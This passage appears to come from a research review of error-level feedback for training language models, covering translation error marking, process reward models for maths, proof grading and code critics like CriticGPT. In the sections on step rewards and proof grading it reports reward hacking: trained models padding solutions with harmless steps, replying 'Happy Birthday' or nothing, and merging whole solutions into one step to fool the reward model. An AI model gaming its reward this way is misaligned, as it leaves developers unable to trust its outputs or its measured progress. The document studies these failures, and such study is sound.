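Showing annotators several translations of the same text side by side can also save time, and it doesn't require a marking model. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues tested this with English–Japanese translations. With three on screen, the time per segment fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Annotators read the source once for all three, and an error in one translation can alert them to the same error in another.

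### Judging long documents

A model that marks errors well in a short segment may miss many errors in a long document. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, asked language models to mark translation errors in single segments (103 tokens on average, counting source and translation), whole documents (507 tokens) and groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). The models reported far fewer errors when they received a whole document than when they received its segments one by one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens per document when it received the whole document, and about 1,000 in total when it received the segments separately.

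The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may overlook less. Domhan and Zhu suspect that models rarely encounter tasks that call for such long answers. But even when the models were asked for a single overall score, which is a short answer, the scores became less reliable as the text grew.

Showing the model the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time did help. For groups of five documents, Domhan and Zhu's DeepSeek-V3 judge then ranked 86.6% of system pairs correctly, up from 72.6%, though the evaluation took 156 minutes instead of 46. Fine-tuning a judge on marked texts of different lengths also made its error counts more stable.

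A reviewer asked about each step of the hospital plan, with the whole plan in view, could catch the frozen database but would not be asked about the missing way back. Domhan and Zhu likewise acknowledge that their method can't penalize the omission of a whole sentence. They also did not test whether the models could find coherence or consistency problems across a document. Their results show how length affects the number of errors found, but not whether the judges would find interaction flaws.

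Human evaluations have a similar blind spot when organizers split long texts to reduce the annotators' work. In *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the Google Translate Research Team (2026) cut documents to at most 12 source sentences for the human evaluation of its TranslateGemma models. It divided book chapters into pieces of that size, and annotators judged each piece in isolation. If a character's name changed from one piece to the next, no annotator could have marked the inconsistency.

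### Training on marked errors

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained translation models directly on human MQM marks. They had about 28,000 marked English–German translations and 31,000 Chinese–English ones, written by systems that had competed at WMT. Their method treats three kinds of text differently. It makes correct text before the first error more likely, ignores correct text after that point, and makes every marked error less likely. The loss for a marked span, which training tries to reduce, is

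loss = −w × log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the entire span and w is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation. A major error with a probability of 50% adds about 3.5 to the loss, while one with a probability of 1% adds only 0.05.

Using the probability of the whole span matters because not every token in a marked span is wrong. Suppose the model writes "a blessing in disguise" where the source calls for "adversity", and produces "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The mistake is "dis". The token "guise" is a sensible continuation, and the loss can fall without making "guise" less likely after "dis".

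Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others that reduced the same marks to a judgment of the whole translation. The figures below come from MetricX, an automatic measure where lower scores are better. All the trained versions also used human reference translations.

| Training method | What it uses from the marks | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Nothing | 4.203 | 4.938 |
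| Imitate every translation | Nothing | 3.159 | 4.094 |
| DPO on pairs of translations | Total score of each translation | 3.564 | 4.063 |
| Make translations with errors less likely as a whole | Whether there is any error | 3.158 | 3.993 |
| Imitate only translations without errors | Whether there is any error | 2.950 | 4.004 |
| Train on the marked spans | Place and severity of each error | 2.882 | 3.965 |

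This comparison is cleaner than those on long answers because every method that uses feedback relies on marks from the same people. Training on the spans gave the best result in both language pairs, by a clear margin over DPO in English–German. But discarding every translation with an error achieved about 95% of span training's improvement over the starting model. That requires only a pass or fail for each translation, and a reviewer can stop reading at the first error. Zhang and colleagues argue that reviewers often have to locate an error before they can fail a translation, so marking it may add little work. They didn't measure the time, and they evaluated the trained models only with automatic measures, one of which was trained on the same years' MQM data.

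Marking errors by hand is too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs judgments of new outputs throughout training. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) therefore used xCOMET, a model that predicts error spans and their severity. One version of training gave each token a reward based on the severity of the error it belonged to, if any. Another gave the whole sentence one reward computed from the same predicted spans.

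On English–German text from WMT's 2024 test, token rewards did better with all three translation models. They raised the score on COMET22, an automatic measure where higher is better, from 72.41 to 74.66 for Tower, from 70.39 to 71.12 for Gemma and from 65.40 to 66.43 for NLLB.

The advantage depended on how the researchers turned error severity into rewards. On an English–French test with NLLB, token rewards based on the standard MQM weights (0 for correct text, −1 for a minor error, −5 for a major one and −25 for a critical one) scored 85.97. That was no better than a single reward per sentence (86.08) or ordinary fine-tuning without rewards (86.01). A smoother scale of 8, 4, 2 and 1 raised the score to 87.17. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to large jumps in reward, which can make training unstable. Weights that suit evaluating finished translations can therefore be a poor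 choice for training.

Human judges gave mixed results. On 200 segments from the 2018 test, two translators scored the systems about equally, with averages of 61.5 for the one trained with token rewards and 62.2 for the one trained with sentence rewards. On the 2024 test, which has longer texts, token rewards averaged 82.6 and led by 2.3 points. The lead was larger for longer inputs, where credit assignment is harder. A model made all the error marks in this experiment, so it measures the value of knowing where an error is, but not how much an hour of a human reviewer's work would improve training.

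A developer can also use both kinds of reward at once. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes adding token-level rewards from models that mark errors to rewards for the whole translation. In a human MQM evaluation of ten language pairs, the largest TranslateGemma model made fewer or less serious errors than the original Gemma 3 in seven, was about equal in two, and did worse in Japanese–English, where it mistranslated more names. The developers had also fine-tuned the model on new translations before applying these rewards, and they did not test either kind of reward without the other, so it is unclear how much the marked errors contributed.

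## Labelling each step of a mathematical solution

Many mathematical problems have a known answer, so a program can pass or fail a solution without a human reviewer. Labelling the steps takes a person who can follow the argument. A developer with an answer key therefore has to decide whether step labels are worth any reviewer time. When there is no answer key, as with most proofs, somebody has to read the solution either to judge it as a whole or to label its steps.

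### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model answers incorrectly, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. To measure trace error, people checked 200 solutions per model.

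One version of the model learned only from outcomes. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it to imitate those that ended in the right answer. Another version learned to imitate solutions written by people. The outcome-trained version got 23.5% of answers wrong, close to the other version's 22.3%, but its trace error was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the version trained on human solutions.

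In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and answered 12. Because 12 is correct, checking only the final answer gives the solution full reward.

The researchers also trained reward models to choose among the 96 candidate solutions to each test problem and, in some cases, to guide further training.

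| Training of the model | What chose the final solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
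| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with a step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Nobody labelled steps for either version in the first two rows, though these rows are often taken as a comparison of outcome labels with step labels. Only the step reward model used step labels. To train it, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The fourth and fifth rows compare the two reward models directly, and the step model is only slightly ahead. It also started from the trained outcome model, so it learned from both kinds of label. The trace error rates are noisy as well. The 19.8% in the first row is an average over raters. It would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7%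 if one rater were enough.

The outcome reward model did surprisingly well on trace error, though it was trained only on whether final answers were right. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. In other fields, bad behaviour can help an output be judged good.

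### Collecting 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues moved to harder problems from mathematics competitions and collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They tested how often a reward model could pick a solution with the right answer from many candidates, but didn't train the model that wrote the solutions.

Labellers stopped at the first error, partly so that the task would take about as much work as judging the whole solution right or wrong. As with translations, a person who marks a solution wrong without an answer key has usually already found an error, so pointing it out should add little work. If the solution is correct, both tasks require reading to the end. However, the researchers didn't measure how long either task took.

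To compare candidates, a step reward model has to combine its step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability that step i is correct. If every step scores 0.98, a 20-step solution gets 0.67 and a 40-step solution gets 0.45, so the product slightly favours short solutions. Taking the lowest step score instead would give both 0.98. The choice hardly mattered when selecting from 1,860 candidates per problem. Using the product gave a right answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems and using the minimum gave one for 77.6%, a difference of three problems.

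Both rules assume that a solution is correct if each of its steps is correct. This is reasonable for a derivation, but it fails for the hospital plan. If a reviewer approved each 5-hour task, the plan would score high under either rule, even though the tasks together would overrun the weekend.

The step reward model beat an outcome reward model at every number of candidates tested, and its lead grew as the number of candidates increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority vote.

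The two models in this large-scale comparison differed in more than the type of label they learned from. The outcome model was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large as PRM800K that shared no solutions with it. The labellers for PRM800K mostly saw solutions chosen because they looked convincing but had wrong answers, and in the main phase of labelling only 13% of the solutions were correct. The outcome labels came from an answer check, which passes solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The step model's lead could therefore come from the step labels, the choice of solutions or the mistakes of the answer check.

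### A reward model in place of the labellers

Repeating the comparison properly with people would have been too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used their large step reward model as the labeller. They counted a step as wrong if the model gave it more than a 20% probability of deserving a negative label. They then trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label. The first marked each step up to the first error. The second was a pass or fail from the large model, with a pass only if it counted no step as wrong. The third was a pass or fail from the answer check.

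Step labels gave the best results at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large model's verdicts came second and the answer check came last. The answer check did worse than the large model's verdicts because it accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The gap between step labels and the large model's verdicts is more relevant here, because both come from the same judgments and differ only in whether they locate the error.

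However, the experiment measures the value of that location per labelled solution, and the labels came from a model that applies one standard throughout. People would have been less consistent, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain with their labels.

The researchers used the same set-up to test a way of choosing which solutions to label. They scored 1,000 solutions to each problem with a small reward model. They then filled four fifths of the training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, and the rest with the highest-scoring solutions that remained. Judging by the slopes of the fitted lines, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. A wrong solution with a high score must contain at least one step that the reward model scores incorrectly, so labelling it improves the model more than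 labelling an obvious mistake.

The gain per reviewer hour may be smaller, since people probably need longer to find the mistake in a convincing solution. But the method makes good use of the answer check, which identifies solutions that contain an error without taking any reviewer time, so people can spend their time locating the error.

Lightman and colleagues also offer an explanation for the weaker result of Uesato and colleagues. In their own data, a few step labels gave similar performance to many outcome labels, but a larger number of step labels performed better than the outcome labels.

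### Labels from sampled continuations

Developers soon found a way to label steps without people. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had a model continue several times from each step of a solution, then compared the final answers with the known answer. A "hard" label marks a step as good (1) if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, and a "soft" label is the share of continuations that do. If three of eight continuations from step 4 reach the right answer, step 4 gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375.

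Hard labels from four continuations matched the researchers' hand labels on 86% of 160 steps. Sampling more continuations made the hard labels less accurate because at least one continuation from a wrong step was more likely to reach the right answer by luck. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four continuations and 81% with sixteen.

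*Math-Shepherd* then used the resulting reward models to train solvers, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 28.6% of the competition problems before reinforcement learning, 31.3% after training with an outcome reward model and 33.0% after training with step rewards. On the grade-school problems, the figures were 77.9%, 81.8% and 84.1%. All the labels came from the same answer key, so the step labels required much more computation but no extra reviewer time.

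Such a label measures the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, not whether the step is correct. These can differ because a capable model can recover from a wrong step, and a weak one can fail on a hard problem even after a correct step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* by training the same kind of reward model on step labels from different sources.

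They used two tests. In ProcessBench, a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or say that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. In the other test, the reward model picked one of eight solutions, and they checked only its final answer.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers when picking one of eight |
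|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Training on human labels gave by far the best overall results at finding errors, despite using the smallest training set. The advantage was largest on hard problems. On grade-school problems, the model trained on human labels had an F1 of 68.2, below the 74.0 of the model trained on 860,000 samples with continuation labels. On olympiad-level problems, the human-label model scored 44.3 and the continuation-label model 19.8, even though the human labels covered only problems from the easier MATH dataset.

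When the task was picking a right answer, the differences were small and the order of the first three rows reversed. None of these reward models beat a majority vote among the eight solutions, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that many existing step reward models gave their lowest score to the step stating the final answer, so they were partly scoring the outcome instead of the steps. A developer who compares sources of step labels only by final-answer accuracy could therefore choose the one that is worst at finding errors.

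The researchers combined two automatic sources of labels by keeping only the solutions for which the sampled continuations and the judge model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, but a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used no step rewards

Despite these results, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained one of the best-known reasoning models, R1-Zero, without step labels. It rewarded the model for correct final results and for following a set format on mathematics, code and logic problems. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek used the same kind of reward to train reasoning in R1, a later model with more readable output.

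*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not relying on step rewards. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and manual labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model, a failure called reward hacking, and retraining the reward model takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek found step reward models useful for ranking finished solutions, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It adds that its failures don't show that the method can't work.

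The third reason applies to any learned judge. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks and limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 training steps of R1, because longer use risked the same problem. The answer check was harder to exploit mainly because it followed a rule. An equally reliable way to check steps would remove the third reason but not the other two.

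In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied how step rewards go wrong. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, so a model can increase its reward by adding steps that score well. Steps that discuss how to approach a problem are an easy way to do this because they contain little that could be wrong. In their experiments, training with summed rewards collapsed by the 25th update, and the model learned to talk about the problem without solving it. By the 80th update, its average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

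### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If w is the step with the lowest reward and r stands for the step rewards, then

credit for step t = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Suppose a solution has step rewards of 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, and the third step is wrong. Summing the rewards gives the four steps credits of 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, so even the wrong step gets a small positive credit. Using the minimum gives the first three steps −0.6 and the last 0. Adding two harmless opening remarks worth 0.9 each would raise the summed credit at the start from 1.8 to 3.6 but leave the minimum at −0.6. The researchers used a smooth approximation to the minimum rule that gives most of the weight to low rewards.

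The table shows the average score on the five tests for three base models. The last column gives scores for models trained with step rewards on all problems and an answer key for a tenth of them.

| Base model | Before training | Answer checks | Step rewards, minimum | Step rewards and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
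| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step rewards did about as well as answer checks, and on one test they reached the same accuracy with roughly 30% as many training updates. Combining them did best with every base model. The four-point lead in the first row calls for caution, because almost all of it comes from one test, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5 and each method alone scored 60.0. On the other four tests, all three methods averaged between 45 and 46.

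Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around the 270th update, the model trained only on step rewards began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows. A polite phrase scores well because it contains no mathematical error, and the reward model can't detect that the solution is missing. The answer checks on a tenth of the problems were enough to stop this.

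Newer work shows the same weakness. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the solver learned to write one sensible opening sentence about an equation and then stop. After the researchers retrained the reward model, the solver put its entire solution into one long step, so there was again only one step to judge. The problem also appears outside mathematics. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a run in which the step reward kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

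Answer checks also miss some flaws. In one run that combined an answer check with a step reward model, the model being trained began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check passed them, and the step reward model didn't penalize the repetition because its training data contained no such examples. Training collapsed within five updates.

### Grading whole proofs

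Checking the final answer doesn't work for a proof, because the argument itself is the result. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader that reads an entire proof, lists its faults and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe omission gets 0.

The training data began with overall scores from mathematical experts. The grader's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so it could still earn full reward if it gave a bad proof the right score but listed faults that didn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts rate the grader's written analyses, and trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. When they included this model's rating in the grader's reward, the average quality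 of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. The second model also measured this improvement, so part of it may reflect the grader learning to write analyses that this model rates highly.

The model that writes the proofs also has to review its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its own review

A model that writes a worthless proof and honestly explains its faults scores up to 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it scores 0. A model that writes a sound proof and reviews it accurately scores 1.

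Unlike step rewards, this method gives the whole proof a single score and uses localized feedback, in the form of named faults, to make that score trustworthy and to guide revision. On the hardest problems, the system pairs each promising proof with reviews that found faults in it and writes a new version, repeating this for up to 16 rounds.

It also made the experts' work easier, because they could check the faults the grader listed in its several reviews of each new proof instead of finding faults unaided. In the last two rounds of training, automatic checks replaced the experts. A proof got a low score if enough reviews reported faults that the second model confirmed, and a score of 1 if no review identified a genuine fault.

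Experts judged that the finished system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Whole-proof grading can therefore train a very strong prover, although Shao and colleagues didn't train the same model with step rewards for comparison.

DeepSeek thus trained two leading reasoning systems on whole-output judgments, checking answers against known ones and grading each proof as a whole. These reports don't establish what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic train on.

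### Finding the first error in newer tests

A grader that names faults has to be good at finding them, and recent tests suggest general-purpose models were still uneven at this in late 2025. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Agentic*, gave models 506 worked solutions to judge as correct or incorrect. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each right less than 65% of the time. On another 347 items, models had to identify the first wrong step and the type of error, which proved harder. They often flagged a step close to the error but misidentified the cause. They were weaker still at proposing a useful next step to repair the solution.

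Stronger models have since replaced these three. GPT-4o, an older model, produced the test's labels for the location and type of each error, so some of the answers marked wrong may be better than the labels.

A proof can skip a case even if every sentence in it is true. A test that asks for the number of the wrong step then has no correct answer.

### Proof flaws that belong to no step

Suppose a model has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It writes that if n is even, then n² is even too, so the sum is even. It then concludes that the claim holds for every n, without considering odd n. A reviewer can mark the conclusion as wrong because it doesn't follow from the earlier steps, just as a reviewer of the hospital plan could mark step 8 for contradicting step 3. But if the model stops before the conclusion, every step is correct, and a reviewer can find the flaw only by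 comparing the whole proof with the question.

Sometimes a single step leaves out a case. Lightman and colleagues show a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The model counted five favourable outcomes, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. But when Bob chooses, he has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him, so ten of the 30 outcomes are favourable and the answer is 1/3. The reward model missed the error even though it occurs in a specific step. To catch it, a reader has to think of a possibility that the text doesn't mention.

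A circular argument is purely an interaction flaw. The proof of one lemma relies on a second lemma, whose proof relies on the first. Each proof is valid if the reader accepts the other lemma. A reviewer who has read both proofs can only choose arbitrarily which one to mark as wrong.

The rubric that Shao and colleagues used covers such flaws because it applies to the whole proof and lists omissions as grounds for a lower score. Proof assistants such as Lean are stricter. They accept a formal proof only when every case is closed and every lemma rests on something already proved, so they reject proofs with missing cases or circular reasoning.

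Step labels also suit mathematics unusually well because each line of a proof is supposed to follow from earlier ones. When two parts of a proof conflict, a careful reader can usually find an invalid inference to mark. The steps of a plan are not inferred from one another in this way. For example, training the emergency department doesn't follow logically from exporting the records, so a reviewer who checks the reasoning within each step has no particular reason to compare the two.

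## Written critiques of code and how models train on them

A computer can check a program by running tests, much as it can check a mathematical solution against an answer key. But a failed test doesn't explain the mistake, and many requests for code come without tests. A written critique can help in both cases if someone can write a good one and the trainer can turn it into a signal for the model.

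### Planting bugs to train a critic

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Current models are far stronger, but the project shows how training data shapes the flaws that a critic looks for. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into short Python programs written by ChatGPT, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To make the bugs harder to find, they also checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

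The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings and then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

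CriticGPT gives localized feedback by attaching each comment to a passage it quotes from the program. But its own training relied on whole-output judgments, because each reward applied to an entire critique.

Planting bugs made those judgments more reliable. A contractor who knows about a bug can easily tell whether a critique caught it, and contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in an automated evaluation.

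### Bugs caught and bugs invented

Contractors working without help took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one program. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. The programs in the training data averaged only 300 to 400 tokens, so even short code takes a long time to review carefully. The workers in the experiment by Wu and colleagues needed about six minutes to mark and correct a 100-word answer.

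On planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure, 63%, for the comparison with ordinary ChatGPT as the critic. An earlier reviewer had already caught the natural bugs, so the result doesn't show how well CriticGPT finds errors that people usually miss.

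According to McAleese and colleagues, the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some contractors also did not know particular Python libraries, and some of the planted bugs were very hard to spot.

A critic that reports more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. In one published example, a program should open files only inside a folder called /safedir, and it checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a file in a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir_old, would pass the check. In the same critique, it described opening files in read-only mode as a possible source of vulnerabilities, which greatly overstated a minor point.

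The researchers could adjust this trade-off without retraining the critic. They generated 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with two comments and another scores 1.6 with five. A bonus of 0.1 per comment selects the short critique (2.2 against 2.1), while a bonus of 0.2 selects the long one (2.6 against 2.4). The best setting for training is unknown because the researchers would have had to collect data and train a model separately at each setting, which was too expensive.

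People working with CriticGPT received its critique as a draft and mainly checked what it had found, deleting comments more often than they added new ones. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs, a better balance than any model achieved alone. In 60% of cases, other contractors preferred them to critiques written without the model's help.

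A good critique can also change a whole-output judgment. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

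In a harder test, critiques made no significant difference. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, without running the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find a correct one for each problem, but CriticGPT made only one attempt at each critique and often missed the bug.

OpenAI found that reviewers catch more bugs with CriticGPT's help, but it did not compare a coding model trained on assisted judgments with one trained on unassisted judgments. The experiments therefore do not measure how much more a model learns from each hour of review when reviewers use a critic.

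### Why planted bugs favour local flaws

OpenAI acknowledges that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer, whereas its work covers "errors that can be pointed out in one place". This limit comes partly from how the contractors planted bugs. They started with a finished program, changed something and described the change, so the bug usually had an obvious location, the edited line. The critic then earned high ratings for quoting that line and explaining what was wrong with it.

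There is some evidence that CriticGPT specialized in this way. McAleese and colleagues report that reinforcement learning taught it to leave out many types of error that were less common among the planted bugs. If contractors rarely plant dispersed flaws, a critic may also learn not to report them.

Some interaction flaws can be planted. A contractor could edit step 8 of a sound version of the hospital plan so that the emergency department uses the old database until Sunday noon. This single edit would contradict the freeze in step 3, and a critic could quote step 8. The overrun is harder to plant because it comes from twelve reasonable durations that add up to 60 hours. Adding 12 hours to one task would produce the same total, but that task would look suspicious by itself. The contractor could also delete the step for restoring the old system, but the critic would then have no passage to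 quote.

A developer could ask contractors to make several coordinated edits and write one description of their combined effect. This would probably take longer than planting ordinary bugs, and the critique format would have to allow comments on several passages at once or on the whole output.

### Reviewers that can search the whole codebase

CriticGPT reviewed one block of code at a time and couldn't open other files. A later OpenAI reviewer, trained as part of the coding models gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max, can search a project's entire repository of files and run code. Both abilities improved its recall, the share of real problems it finds, and its precision, the share of its reports that are correct.

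Trębacz (2025), who also helped develop CriticGPT, likewise reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a reviewer with access to the whole repository does significantly better than one given only the changed lines. By November 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking every proposed code change inside the company, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive.

A reviewer needs this wider view to notice that a change in one file breaks an assumption in another. But an improvement in overall recall could come mostly from bugs within a single file, which are also easier to understand with more context. Developers' reactions are an even weaker guide to interaction flaws, because developers can't react to flaws that the reviewer missed.

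### Training on corrected programs

The simplest way to learn from a critique is to use it to repair an output and then imitate the repaired version. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) tested this with CodeGen-Mono, a small coding model, on 974 basic Python problems. The model wrote 30 programs for each problem, and on 321 problems all 30 failed the tests. A pass-or-fail signal was no use on those problems because there was no successful program to reinforce.

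For each of these problems, a contractor chose a faulty program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong and corrected it with as few edits as possible. One program was meant to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list, but it added up the three smallest numbers of any kind. The contractor explained that the program should ignore negative numbers and zero.

The researchers trained a second copy of CodeGen-Mono on 44 of the contractors' corrections, so that it could repair a program when given a critique. They then gave it critiques of faulty programs for 128 other problems. It repaired 78 of the programs well enough to pass the tests. Finally, they trained the original model to write those 78 repaired programs from the problem descriptions alone.

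The share of new problems that the model solved on the first attempt rose from 26% to 36%. Training on the contractors' own corrections for the same problems gave 33%, and training on the reference solutions supplied with the dataset gave 22%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions differed too much from the model's usual style, whereas the repaired programs stayed close to it.

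Contractors took 27 minutes on average to write both a critique and a correction for a program. At that rate, doing both for all 172 programs used in training would take about 77 hours, although the method needs human corrections for only 44 of them. The 27 minutes covers both tasks, so it doesn't show how much time a developer would save by collecting only critiques.

The contractors' critiques clearly contained useful information. Before any special training, the repair model passed the tests in at least one of ten attempts on 13.8% of problems, but this fell to 4.0% when the researchers shuffled the critiques so that each accompanied the wrong program. After training, the model succeeded less often when a critique covered several bugs. Chen and colleagues propose giving it feedback on one bug at a time, but if the flaws depend on one another, this could produce the inconsistent, half-revised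 versions that CH-Wang and colleagues warned about. The selection of programs also favoured local flaws, because contractors chose programs that were easy to fix and the researchers discarded corrections that changed half of the program or more.

### Combining critiques with preferences

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to summaries of Reddit posts and compared critiques with preferences. For each of 5,000 posts, a worker chose between two summaries, described the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A GPT-3 model used each critique to write five revised summaries, and a model chose the one that best followed the critique. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to write the chosen summaries without the critiques in its input.

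Judges preferred the critique-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on the workers' ideal summaries. The researchers used the preferences to train a reward model that picked the best of 64 summaries. This did better than training on critiques alone, but required generating 64 summaries for every post. When the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the critique-trained model, the figure rose to 50.8%, which suggests that critiques and preferences contain partly different information.

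This experiment also measured how much a model can improve its output just by trying again, a question that CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment on marked spans left open. Judges preferred revisions to the original summaries 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a critique and 63.9% of the time when it had one. Since 50% would mean no improvement, about two thirds of the gain came from asking the model to revise at all. The critiques still influenced what the model changed. Revisions fixed the problem the worker had named in 49.6% of cases with the critique and 30.8% without it.

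The quality of the critiques also matters. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reported roughly human-level summaries after training on only 100 critiques. When Scheurer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 critiques from hired workers, the trained model did worse than the model that had written the original summaries. The researchers had written the earlier critiques themselves and had often spelled out what the summary should include.

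### Learning from revised answers

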